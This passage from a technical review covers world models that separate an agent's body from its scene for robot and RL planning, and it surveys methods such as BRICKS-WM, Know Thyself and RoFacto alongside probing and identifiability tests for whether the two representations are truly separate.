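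A further test changed only the background and kept the effects of actions and the rewards the same. In two tasks, 79 and 74 per cent of the change in the latent fell in the two reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44 and 46 per cent in the corresponding halves of the original latent. This suggests that the division moved background information out of the relevant groups, though about a quarter of the change still reached them. The evidence would be stronger with a matching test that moved only the cup. If the irrelevant groups simply reacted more strongly to every change, they would receive most of that change too.

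### Separation and planning can improve independently

A cleaner division doesn't necessarily produce better plans. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) describes FactorWorld, which divides a latent into the fixed scene, the agent and the other moving objects, and reports both how cleanly it divides the latent and how well it plans.

Each scene has 16 versions, which combine four recorded paths for the agent with four for the other objects. Training keeps the agent part constant when only the other objects' path changes, and keeps the object part constant when only the agent's path changes. It also requires each part to predict the positions and movements of what it represents, because a part that never changed would meet the first requirement but be useless.

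Shi and colleagues measured interference in each part as the change caused by the wrong path divided by the change caused by the part's own path. In a simple grid world with LeWM, the model that DWM also extended, this ratio fell from 0.51 to 0.13 for the agent part and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the object part. In CARLA, the ratio for the object part fell only from 7.38 to 6.51, so that part still responded far more to the agent than to the other cars.

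For planning, they kept the full latent and used the separate parts to correct its estimates of the agent's position, the goal and any obstacles. In the grid world, the corrections raised success from 78.8 per cent with the full latent alone to 82.4 per cent. Using only the agent part gave 75.3 per cent. In the two driving simulators, the corrections added 0.4 percentage points in one and nothing in the other.

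The choice of planner affected success much more than the division did. In the grid world, agents using the same undivided latent succeeded 13.6 per cent of the time with a standard search over action sequences and 78.8 per cent with a planner that built a map. In one driving simulator, adding the divided parts reduced the standard search's success from 89.6 to 83.8 per cent, so a division can reduce interference and still make a particular planner perform worse.

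### Distractions that react to the agent

The equation for exogenous state fails when a distraction reacts to the agent. If a person watching the robot steps back whenever the arm swings towards them, their next position depends on the arm, so they belong in x even if they don't affect the task. The same applies to the bird in the example from Wang and colleagues, so a method that separates the state only by controllability has to keep it.

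Also dividing the state by relevance to reward solves this in principle. Wang and colleagues describe a version of Denoised MDP with a third latent for things that the agent affects but that don't affect the reward or any other latent. They preferred the simpler version for their experiments because the third latent lengthened training and sometimes lowered performance. TIA could also put the person in s⁻, since its distraction model receives actions. But its two models can't exchange information, so the distraction model can't predict when the person will step back unless s⁻ also contains the arm's position.

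Other drivers react too, and they matter for planning. If the agent cuts in front of another car, that car may brake. Iso-Dream's action-free branch predicts the same future for the other car whether or not the agent cuts in. A new image can correct the prediction only after the agent has acted. The traffic in FactorWorld's training data followed fixed paths, so its tests couldn't reveal this.

A moving camera causes a different failure because it lets the agent control the image of an exogenous object. Iso-Dream had this problem in CARLA, where the camera was on the agent's car and steering could change every pixel. Pan and colleagues treated the view of other vehicles as partly controllable, using masks that could split each pixel between the controllable and uncontrollable branches.

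## Separate dynamics for body and scene

Iso-Dream's two branches run independently, so its action-free branch can't predict what happens to a cup that the arm pushes. Many other models with a divided latent predict both parts with one network, which can predict the effect of the push but can't be split into parts for separate reuse.

To see why, suppose a command of size a moves the arm's hand by 2a centimetres, and the cup moves with the hand while they touch. A joint model could learn

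hand' = hand + 2a
cup' = cup + 2a.

The latent divides neatly into hand and cup, but the 2 in the second equation is a fact about the arm's motor. If a new arm moves only 1 centimetre per unit of command, both equations are wrong, although the cup hasn't changed. Now suppose the second equation is

cup' = cup + (hand' − hand).

An engineer who changes the arm then has to replace only the first equation, because the cup's equation depends on how the hand moved and not on the command.

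A trained network spreads the 2 over many weights, so nobody can edit it directly, and retraining can worsen the network's predictions for bodies it has already learned. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *XEWorld*, adapted a video world model to a Franka arm using 25 recordings. The model's image error for the Franka fell by 30 per cent, but its error for a UR5 arm that it had already learned rose by 69 per cent.

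### Known kinematics and a learned scene

The body's equation often doesn't need learning. A manufacturer supplies the robot's shape and joint layout, and many robots accept commands such as "move the gripper 2 centimetres left", whose result is easy to calculate. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, combined such a calculation with a learned model of the scene. Their forward model is

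p(r' | r, a) × p(o_w' | o_w, r, r', a).

Here r is the robot's measured pose, which serves as z_self. The counterpart of z_world is o_w, the camera image with the robot blacked out. A prediction takes four steps:

1. The system projects a 3D model of the robot into the camera's view to get a mask, and blacks out those pixels.
2. A formula calculates the robot's next pose from its present pose and the command.
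3. The same projection gives the robot's next mask.
4. A network predicts the next image from the blacked-out image, both masks, the poses and the command. Training counts only its errors outside the robot.

To change arms, the engineer swaps the formula and the 3D model and keeps the network.

The planner also needed a change. It searches for commands whose predicted result matches a goal picture, and Hu and colleagues used pictures with the object in place and no robot. A comparison of all the pixels treats the arm as an error, so the planner tended to pull the arm back towards its base. They replaced it with

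cost = λ × (robot's distance from its goal pose) + (difference outside the robot),

which ignores the arm's final pose if λ is 0.

The models learned from data collected on a WidowX200, a cheap arm with five joints. Hu and colleagues then tested them on two arms with seven joints (a simulated Fetch and a real Franka) without any training data from either. A push counted as a success if the object ended within 5 centimetres of its goal, and a pick-and-place attempt if it ended within 2.5 centimetres.

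| Forward model | Planning cost | Push, simulated Fetch | Pick and place, simulated Fetch | Push, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | all pixels | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided | all pixels | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 |
| Undivided | robot and world separate | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 30 |
| Divided | robot and world separate | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 22 of 30 |

The table varies the model and the cost independently, so it shows what each contributes. Dividing the forward model had no effect unless the cost also treated the robot separately. With that cost, it raised success on the real arm from 20 to 73 per cent. The undivided model drew the WidowX200 on top of the new arm, and it often predicted that an object would move little or not at all.

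The low count of 8 successes in pick and place partly reflects the difficulty of the task, since the same method succeeded only 55 per cent of the time on the original arm. Hu and colleagues also tried translating images of the Fetch into images of the WidowX200, with a translation learned from 12,000 Fetch images. This gave 12 successful pushes but no successes in pick and place, where the planner nearly always chose an unstable grasp.

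Training on more robots also helped. After training on 83,000 videos, most of them showing other arms, the full method succeeded in 27 of 30 pushes with the Franka. The undivided model with the all-pixel cost improved from 0 successful pushes to 11.

The scene network still depends on the robot. It receives the command, so it can learn "cup + 2a". This does no harm as long as a command produces the same hand movement on every arm, as it did in these tests. The network also receives the robot's silhouette, and a robot with a very different shape would give it a silhouette unlike any in its training data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

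### Keeping the body and changing the task

An engineer who wants to give the same robot new tasks can instead reuse the body model. *Pre-Training Robo-Centric World Models For Efficient Visual Control* introduces RCWM, a model designed for this, which has separate forward models for the robot and its environment. A few robot masks guide the division. An attention mechanism lets the environment model use the robot's predicted movement.

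RCWM first learns the robot's dynamics on one set of tasks and then continues learning on others. On Meta-world, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, it learned new tasks with less experience than DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 needed. RCWM also had the masks, so the separate dynamics may not account for the whole gain.

Its body predictions stayed almost the same when random noise replaced the image of the environment. This is good evidence that the body model doesn't rely on the scene.

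### Learning the body, the scene and the interface

BRICKS-WM, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, uses camera images to learn a forward model of the body, a forward model of the scene, and the signal between them. It does not require masks or a formula for the body.

The encoder produces two vectors, called slots, one for the agent and one for the background. It divides each location in the image between the slots according to how well the location matches each one. If a location matches the agent slot with a score of 2 and the background slot with a score of 0, the agent slot gets 88 per cent of it. After three rounds, each slot has collected features mainly from the locations where it got the larger share.

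Two decoders then turn the slots into images, and a mask m from the agent slot mixes the images pixel by pixel, as in TIA. A penalty on the size of m makes the agent slot cover as little of the image as possible. The penalty relies on the agent taking up less of the image than its surroundings, so a camera close enough for the arm to fill most of the image could swap the roles of the two slots.

For the first 10,000 updates, the model only learns to reproduce images, so that the slots can stabilize before it has to predict anything. Then it learns the forward model described earlier, in which the body influences the scene only through the interface latent i. Here, a small interface network produces i, which has just four numbers. Unlike the scene network in *Know Thyself*, the scene model receives neither the command nor the robot's shape.

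Four numbers can still carry a great deal if they are precise enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the interface for differing from random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number with a bell-shaped distribution, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero for a number that is pure noise and 3.8 for a precise signal with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1. The training loss multiplies this penalty by 0.01 and adds it to the model's other errors, so a detail should pass through only if it reduces the error in the predicted scene by more than the weighted penalty it adds. The body's speed should pass through because it determines how the floor moves past the camera, but the angle of a knee usually shouldn't.

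With no penalty, training became unstable. With a weight of 1, the interface couldn't carry enough, and performance fell on the two running tasks.

The penalty doesn't fix what the numbers mean. Two robots could both send signals that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while +1 means "the floor moves left" for one robot and "the floor moves right" for the other. Zhang and colleagues treat the penalty as an aid to reuse, not a guarantee. The new robot learns the old code during transfer:

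1. The new model copies the encoder, the scene model and the background decoder from the old task.
2. Training freezes the encoder's shared weights and the core of the scene model, but it can still adjust the scene model's output layers.
3. The body model, the interface network, the agent slot's starting vector and the reward predictor all start from scratch.
4. A small adapter changes i to i + g(i) before it reaches the scene model. The network g outputs 0 at first, so the adapter initially changes nothing.

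Since the scene model's core can't change, training reduces errors in the predicted background mostly by changing the signal. The interface network therefore learns to send signals that already make the scene model predict, for example, a floor moving left.

### Disturbing the interface

Zhang and colleagues tested what the interface controls by having the model imagine a simulated cheetah running and adding a slow wave to one of the four numbers. In one example, the imagined floor rose and fell with the wave but didn't shift sideways.

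Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test for each number over 50 imagined steps, in five recordings that the model hadn't trained on. The disturbance changed 15.6 to 17.1 per cent of the background pixels and 3.3 to 4.2 per cent of the foreground pixels. Background pixels were therefore 3.7 to 5.2 times as likely to change. They take this as evidence that the interface mainly drives the background and doesn't carry details of the agent's appearance.

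The architecture makes much of this result inevitable. The body model never receives i, so disturbing i can't directly move the imagined cheetah. The foreground can change only indirectly, for example if the mask is partly transparent and the floor shows through. The test confirms that the scene model uses its input, but a scene model that stored the cheetah's knee angles in i could also pass. Disturbing each of the four numbers changed a similar share of the background, so the percentages don't suggest that each number has a separate role.

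### Reusing the scene model

Zhang and colleagues tested reuse on four simulated tasks with three bodies: a two-legged walker that has to walk or run, a cheetah that has to run, and a one-legged hopper. The table shows the score on each new task after 500,000 steps. Each row gives the source of the frozen scene model, except the last two, which are for methods that learned the new task from scratch.

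| Source | Walker Walk | Walker Run | Cheetah Run | Hopper Hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | – | 746 | 722 | 321 |
| Walker Run | 940 | – | 566 | 97 |
| Cheetah Run | 780 | 318 | – | 249 |
| Hopper Hop | 653 | 309 | 598 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 958 | 636 | 821 | 281 |
| TD-MPC2 | 952 | 662 | 455 | 194 |

The best result relative to learning from scratch is the transfer from Walker Walk to Walker Run, which scored 746 against DreamerV3's 636. But these two tasks have the same body and differ only in target speed. An engineer with a new arm needs transfers that change the body, and the results for the ten of those were mixed. Only one, Walker Walk to Hopper Hop, scored higher than DreamerV3, and its 40-point lead is well within the spread between runs. Five beat TD-MPC2, three of them on Cheetah Run, where TD-MPC2 did badly. Transferring the scene model from Cheetah Run to Walker Run gave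 only 318, half of DreamerV3's score.

Even the gain on Walker Run may have little to do with the scene model. The new agent also inherits an encoder that has already learned to process images of the walker. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the inherited encoder and decoder but reset the core of the scene model:

| Transfer | 100,000 steps: kept | 100,000 steps: reset | 500,000 steps: kept | 500,000 steps: reset |
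|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk to Walker Run | 247 | 221 | 746 | 742 |
| Walker Walk to Cheetah Run | 465 | 316 | 722 | 689 |
| Walker Walk to Hopper Hop | 0 | 21 | 321 | 167 |
| Walker Run to Walker Walk | 750 | 661 | 940 | 951 |

On Walker Run, the final scores are almost identical whether the scene model is kept or reset, so most of the advantage over DreamerV3 probably comes from inherited perception. Keeping the scene model gave a head start in three of the four transfers, but variation between runs could explain each difference. The final gap is larger on Hopper Hop, but the reset version's scores there averaged 167 with a spread of 215.

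These tasks also require little of a scene model, since the floor moves past as the camera follows the body and there are no objects to push. It is still unclear whether four numbers are enough to describe a hand pushing, tipping or grasping an object.

### When the arm presses on a fixed object

Suppose the hand is 2 centimetres from a vice bolted to the table, and the agent plans five commands that each move the hand 1 centimetre towards the vice.

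| After command | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's predicted movement (cm) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hand's actual movement (cm) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In BRICKS-WM, the scene doesn't affect the body's predicted motion, so the vice, like the wall discussed earlier, doesn't stop the imagined hand unless z_self encodes it. Otherwise, the hand is 3 centimetres inside the metal by the fifth command. The formula in *Know Thyself* also omits the scene's effect on the body, but this mattered less there because a light object on a table hardly slows the arm.

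A new image after every command would keep the error to 1 centimetre, but the model gets no new images while it plans many steps ahead. On many arms, the motors push harder the further the hand is from the controller's target position. The model doesn't predict this distance, so it also can't distinguish a light touch from a hard press.

*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes RoFacto, a system that leaves the correction to the scene model. RoFacto replays the commands in a simulation that contains only the robot, to find the path the robot would take in empty space, called the nominal trajectory. It draws the robot moving along that path and gives the drawing to a video model, along with an image of the scene and the depth of the scene and the gripper. The video model then predicts what the camera will record, including the robot.

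In the vice example, the drawing shows the hand moving 5 centimetres, but the predicted video can show it stopping after 2. The body model still needs no information about the scene, so an engineer can replace it, but the scene model has to learn how contact changes the robot's path.

Kim and colleagues measured how much harder this makes the prediction by also training a version on the path the robot actually took, which no robot can know in advance. Using the nominal path instead raised the squared image error by roughly 16 per cent for a real arm and 80 per cent for a simulated humanoid. Contact is only part of the reason, because the simulated controller may also differ from the real one.

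Predicting the result of contact remained difficult. An automatic judge used RoFacto's predicted videos to classify attempts as successes or failures. It was right for 75 per cent of 160 humanoid clips and 66 per cent of 100 clips of an arm, where guessing would give 50. For a version that received the robot's path as numbers instead of a drawing, the judge was right for 70.6 and 49 per cent.

The drawings helped more with new robots. On two unseen combinations of arm and gripper, RoFacto reproduced the video more accurately than the version with numbers. On an unseen arm with a five-fingered hand, RoFacto with no further training outperformed the version with numbers, which had been further trained on 575 clips of that robot but had to learn a new input layer for the hand. However, RoFacto needs a 3D model of the robot, the camera's position and a faithful simulation of the controller.

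### An interface with a fixed meaning

A new robot has to learn BRICKS-WM's interface because its four numbers have no meaning set in advance. For a robot that drives or walks, an engineer can choose a signal that already means the same thing on every body. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics*, use the movement of the robot's camera. (They are not the group behind Denoised MDPs.) On flat ground this takes three numbers: the distance forwards, the distance sideways and the angle of the turn. With Δ for this movement, the forward model of their system, Hourglass, is in outline

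p(Δ | z_self, a) × p(z_world' | z_world, Δ).

The body model is a set of equations with a few measured constants, such as the robot's top speed and how quickly it responds to a command. The scene model never receives the command or the robot's identity. Its training data came from virtual cameras moving through a simulated building with no robot in it.

Wang and colleagues tested the scene model on robots whose data they had removed from training. Its error in imagined depth images rose by only 2.5 per cent for a wheeled-legged robot and 1.6 per cent for a humanoid. The model still needed training images taken from the height of the robot's camera. Removing the humanoid's data left few images from about 1.5 metres, and the model became 10 per cent less accurate at interpreting the humanoid's images.

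The policy also receives the constants that describe the body. In tests on seven simulated robots among random boxes, it reached its goal in 81.8 per cent of attempts, and in 72.6 per cent when Wang and colleagues withheld the constants. Policies trained separately for each robot did no better.

Three minutes of driving were enough to measure the constants for a real wheeled robot that the system had never trained on. The robot then reached every goal in four indoor runs without a collision, at no more than 0.25 metres a second. When the researchers replayed one run and changed only the turning speed in the body model, halving or doubling it, the predicted views turned less or more to match.

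The separation hardly affected navigation. In a simpler version of the system, success rates were within about one percentage point of each other whether the scene model received the camera's movement or the robot's commands. As with BRICKS-WM when trained from scratch, the benefit is reuse, not better control of a robot the model was trained on. Reuse also has limits, as a new robot longer than any in training mostly failed by hitting things.

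Hourglass doesn't need to model how the scene affects the body because touching anything counts as failure. The agent has to predict whether it would hit a wall, but not what would happen next. A robot arm, however, has to touch objects to do its tasks.

### One world model for many robots

The alternative is to train a single large forward model on many bodies. *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling* (2026) does this with more than 2.1 million recordings from over 20 kinds of robot.

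An undivided model still benefits from commands in a common format. *GreenWAM* (2026) assigns the joints of 20 robot families to 79 shared slots, so that a number in a given slot means the same joint motion on every robot. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026) reports that a learned format shared by all robots adapted better to new robots than a separate action encoder for each. A common format at the input of an undivided model has roughly the same role as an interface latent in the middle of a divided one.

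Joint angles are a poor shared format for predicting video across robots, because the same angles put different arms in different places in the image. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) points out that the robot's geometry and the camera's position largely determine where a command moves the arm in the image. A model that receives only the command's numerical values has to learn this relationship, although an engineer could calculate most of it.

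For XEWorld, Chen and colleagues recorded five two-armed robots doing the same 25 tasks in identical scenes. They trained models on three of the robots and tested them on the other two, a Franka and a Piper. Giving the model a picture of how the robot's pixels should move, instead of joint angles, raised the overlap between the predicted and true robot from 0.53 to 0.67 for the Franka and from 0.36 to 0.77 for the Piper. Adding nine still images of the new robot barely increased the overlap further. A drawing of the robot in the right pose at every step raised it to 0.82 for the Franka and 0.84 for the Piper.

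Chen and colleagues conclude that these models depend more on how familiar a robot looks than on how it moves. Across the five robots, image error correlated at 0.81 with difference in appearance and at 0.55 with difference in reach. Five robots are too few to establish that appearance matters more than reach.

All four world models that Chen and colleagues tested produced less accurate images of the two new robots, the Piper and the Franka, but the objects' paths are more relevant to reusing a scene model. All four predicted those paths slightly better with the Piper than with the robots they had trained on, and worse with the Franka, which looks less like those robots. The models may therefore have learned something about objects that carries over to a new body, at least when it looks like the bodies they trained on. For the Franka, using a picture of the robot's motion instead of joint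 angles improved predictions of the robot but not of the objects, whose average error was 16.1 pixels with the picture and 15.4 with joint angles.

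## Testing whether the two representations are separate

Splitting the encoder's output into two parts doesn't guarantee that they hold separate information, so an engineer who wants to replace the arm needs to test whether z_world still depends on the old arm. The most direct test is to try to predict the arm's position from z_world.

### Reading the arm's pose from z_world

A probe is a small model trained on the output of a frozen encoder to predict a known quantity, such as the elbow angle. If a probe that receives only z_world can predict the elbow angle on new data, z_world contains information about the arm. The usual score is R², which falls below 0 if the probe does worse on new data than guessing the average.

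z_world can contain information about the arm even if a linear probe fails to find it. Suppose p is 1 when the arm is on the right and −1 when it is on the left, and k is an unrelated quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If z_world = (k, kp), neither entry correlates with p, so a linear probe scores 0. But multiplying the two entries gives k²p = p, so z_world determines the arm's side exactly. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on probing language models, points out that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the chosen layer.

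A more powerful probe can find more information in a representation, but it can also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. Small neural networks used as probes reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 92.8 per cent on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang call this gap "selectivity", which is unrelated to the Reflective-Ethical Engine's selectivity margin. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that probes need baselines, but says that random labels make an unnatural task. Memorising matters less for a robot, because the researcher can test the probe on arm positions that weren't in its training data.

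Correlations in the data are a bigger problem. While the arm pushes the cup, the two are always close together, so a z_world that contained only the cup would still predict the arm. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, correct for this. If b is the R² from predicting the arm from everything else in the true state, the corrected score is

(R² − b) / (1 − b),

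or 0 if this is negative. With a raw score of 0.7 and b = 0.6, the corrected score is 0.25. However, the correction can hide leakage. A z_world that had lost the cup and kept a blurred copy of the arm could also score 0.6, which the correction would turn into 0. It is safer to collect data in which the arm and the cup vary independently.

### Similarity and mutual information

Other tests compare the two parts with each other. Let p now be the arm's position, and suppose

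z_self = (p, 0) and z_world = (0, p).

The dot product is p × 0 + 0 × p = 0, so the two vectors are at right angles for every position of the arm. DEAR's similarity score would be a perfect 0, even though either vector alone gives the arm's exact position.

The similarity score can also wrongly indicate overlap when the two parts share no information. If z_self = (a, 0) and z_world = (c, 0), where a is the arm's position and c is the position of a cup that moves independently of the arm, the vectors lie along the same line, so the score is 1, the worst possible.

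*Subspace-Decomposed JEPAs* (Thil, Read and colleagues, 2026) makes two parts of LeWM's latent orthogonal by reserving a few entries for progress through the task and the rest for the content of the scene. The paper proves that the training objectives specific to each part act on different entries. It also notes that one encoder still computes both parts, so the objectives can conflict inside it. The proof doesn't rule out both parts encoding the same information.

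Correlations between entries would reveal the duplicate in (p, 0) and (0, p), but not the one in (p, 0) and (0, p²) if p is equally likely to be positive or negative. The result also depends on which vector the researcher measures. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied encoders that output a range of possible latents for each image. Most training methods made the entries of randomly drawn latents less correlated, but made the entries of the average latent, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated.

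Mutual information measures how many bits of information one variable provides about another. It is 0 only if the variables are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence. If p has eight equally likely values, the vectors (p, 0) and (0, p) share 3 bits, which is all the information either contains.

But correctly separated representations can also share information. If the gripper is holding the cup and both are equally likely to be on the left or the right, z_self and z_world should share 1 bit. A better measure of leakage is how much information z_world contains about the arm beyond what the true state of the scene provides. For continuous latents, this usually has to be estimated with a neural network, so a low estimate may only mean that the network failed to detect the leakage.

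### Changing one part at a time

In a swap test, a researcher combines z_self from one scene with z_world from another and decodes the result. The decoded image should show the first scene's arm with the second scene's cup. But if the decoder takes the arm from z_self, the test won't reveal a second copy of the arm in z_world. A good encoder can also fail the test if the swap puts the arm and the cup in the same place, because the decoder never trained on such a scene.

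A perturbation test involves gradually changing one representation and observing what moves in the decoded image. This test, too, misses copies of information that the decoder ignores. The architecture can also guarantee part of the result, as it did when BRICKS-WM perturbed the interface.

For a deletion test, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues train a network to predict the true state from the whole latent. They then replace one entry with its average and measure how far R² falls. Suppose z_self is (p, 0) and z_world is (0, p), the average of p is 0, and the network estimates p by averaging the two copies. Deleting z_world leaves an estimate of p/2. The error then has a quarter of p's variance, so R² falls only from 1 to 0.75. If the network had used only z_self, R² wouldn't have fallen, even though a new network trained on z_world alone would reach an R² of 1. Deletion without retraining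 therefore measures only how much the old network relied on a part. A researcher who wants to know what the part contains should train a new network on it.

Deleting part of the latent can also show what a planner needs. On a block-pushing task, Thil and colleagues had the planner compare only the content part of each predicted latent with the goal, and the agent succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of attempts. With only the progress part, it succeeded in 28 per cent. Removing the split but keeping the extra training objective lowered success from 98 to 96 per cent, which was also LeWM's success rate. They conclude that the split causes the improvement, but each of those figures comes from a single training run.

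### What images alone cannot determine

Even a perfect test can't help if the training data don't determine the right division. Let a and c be independent, with the same bell-shaped distribution around 0, and mix them:

u = (a + c)/√2 and v = (a − c)/√2.

The new quantities, u and v, are also independent and have the same distribution as a and c. One program could draw a and c at random and render the scene, while another could draw u and v, convert them back to a and c, and then render it. Both programs would produce any given image with the same probability, so no learner could tell from the images which pair to recover.

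An encoder with z_self = u and z_world = v would therefore have no mutual information between its parts, even though each part is an equal mixture of arm and cup. Zero mutual information doesn't show that the parts separate self from world.

Locatello and colleagues prove a more general result. For two or more independent factors with any probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. Unlabeled images alone therefore can't determine the factors. The theorem covers only learners that make no assumptions about the model or the data, so learning the factors may still be possible in practice.

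They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers couldn't pick out the good models without labels. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

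### What time and actions add

An agent also knows the order of its images and the actions it took between them. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines what an encoder can learn from the order. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give successive images similar latents while keeping the overall distribution of latents bell-shaped. If each true factor has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, a purely quadratic feature of it has a correlation of 0.81, and a purely cubic feature has a correlation of 0.73. Any curved distortion of the factors therefore makes successive latents less similar, so the best encoder has no such distortion.

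They prove that this recovers the true factors up to a rotation or reflection, provided that the factors are independent and bell-shaped and change by the same kind of random process throughout. But u and v are a reflection of a and c, so the arm and the cup can still be mixed.

How the agent collects data also matters. For a simulated arm with two joints, a linear function of the true joint angles explained 95 per cent of the variation in the latent when the angles followed a suitable random walk. It never explained more than half when the data came from an agent pursuing goals.

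Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, add actions. (They are not the group behind BRICKS-WM or DWM.) They assume that the true state follows

z' = Az + Ba + noise,

with bell-shaped states, actions and noise, and that no information is lost between state and image. Here a is the action, and A and B are tables of fixed weights. They prove that training recovers both the state and the effects of actions, again up to a rotation or reflection, under two conditions:

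- The state must be predictable enough in every direction. If the model can predict between a share m and a share M of the variance, depending on the direction, m must be greater than M². Shares of 0.85 and 0.9 are sufficient, because 0.85 > 0.81, but 0.5 and 0.9 are not.
- The agent must sometimes choose different actions in the same state. If it always moves right when the cup is on the right, the data can't show which changes follow from the command.

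A little random variation barely satisfies the second condition. If the variation has standard deviation σ, a model's squared error can be 1/σ² times as large when the actions vary freely as on the training data, or 100 times as large for σ = 0.1.

This theorem determines what the commands do, but not which entries represent the self. An engineer could define z_self as the directions in which commands move the latent, but that would define the self by what the agent can control in one step.

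### What sparsity and masks add

Sparsity can remove the remaining mixture. A command that moves only the arm changes a but not c, whereas it changes both u and v. A learner trained to minimize the number of entries each action affects should therefore learn a and c.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use this idea in their method, ACF, which compares each action with doing nothing. They prove that ACF recovers each controllable variable, up to relabelling and a one-to-one rescaling, if three conditions hold. The images must determine the state, each variable must respond to at least one action, and each action must change the learned dynamics of at most one entry. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a related result that requires each variable to depend on only a few others.

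ACF matched the true variables with an average R² of 0.996 in a simple grid world. The score was 0.64 in a taxi game, where the passenger moves with the taxi, and 0.49 in a game with a key and a door. The strongest leakage between unmatched variables was 0 in the grid world, 0.35 in the taxi game and 0.71 in the key and door game. A robot arm pushing a cup would cause a similar problem, because the push moves both the arm and the cup.

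*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) looks for sparsity in the image instead of in the actions. Suppose the arm affects 100 pixels and the cup affects another 50. The separate variables a and c have 150 links to pixels in total, while u and v have 300 because each affects all 150 pixels. DSReg starts from a latent that is correct up to a rotation, such as LeJEPA's, and looks for the rotation with the fewest links. The researchers prove that this recovers each variable, up to its order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel.

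That condition fails if the arm and the cup can each appear anywhere in the image, because both can then affect every pixel. The theorem no longer applies in that case, but the practical version might still work, since it measures dependence near individual examples. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested DSReg on a physical robot. The method also doesn't identify which of the recovered variables belong to the robot.

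Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, recover groups of variables, which is closer to what a self-world division needs. Their method, IFactor, groups variables by controllability and reward, as CausalDreamer does. They prove that each group can be recovered up to a one-to-one transformation within the group. The conditions include:

- The images and future rewards, together, determine all the hidden variables, including any leftover influences on the reward.
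- The effect of each variable on the images and rewards varies enough from state to state, which rules out purely linear effects.
- Variables affect each other only with a delay, never within the same time step.

On artificial data that met the conditions, R² was at least 0.97 between each true group and its learned counterpart, and at most 0.25 between groups that didn't match.

The recovered groups still don't correspond to self and world. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, IFactor put the cart in the controllable group and the pole in the uncontrollable one, because a push affects the pole one step after it affects the cart. The same rule could split a robot's arm between the two groups.

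The third condition also fails during contact if the camera is slow. If the arm hits the cup between two images, both seem to move at once. Actions also have different effects in free motion, contact and grasping, which *AnyGoal* (2026) describes as a further difficulty. The paper's analysis assumes that the model can detect which of these is happening.

A mask supplies the label that the other methods lack. It rules out z_self = u, because u alone isn't enough to recover the arm. But it doesn't rule out z_self = (a, c), so the designer also needs an objective that keeps the cup out of z_self.

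### Readable information in undivided models

Information about the agent can be easy to read even from an undivided latent. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) probed two undivided world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

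The probes used 10,000 frames per game, with true positions from the game's memory. The table gives R² for Breakout at each model's best layer:

| Representation | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, network probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
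| DIAMOND, network probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

Neural network probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so the models encode the game state almost linearly. In Pong, linear probes for the ball scored 0.97 with IRIS and 0.98 with DIAMOND. In Breakout, the paddle is the closest thing to the agent's body, but its high score is weak evidence of what the models learned, because probes on raw pixels also scored 0.999.

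Looking only at the best layers' scores also hides some variation. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a network probe scored 0.91. A researcher who used only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer no longer encoded the ball's position.

A probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses which causal claims such tests can support. To test whether IRIS uses this information, Xinyu Zhang shifted the activity in a middle layer along the direction that a linear probe had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted codes more (correlation of about 0.97). Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times as much effect as shifts along the ball's.

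This is evidence that IRIS uses the information. However, a large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured how much the predictions changed but not whether the predicted paddle moved the right way.

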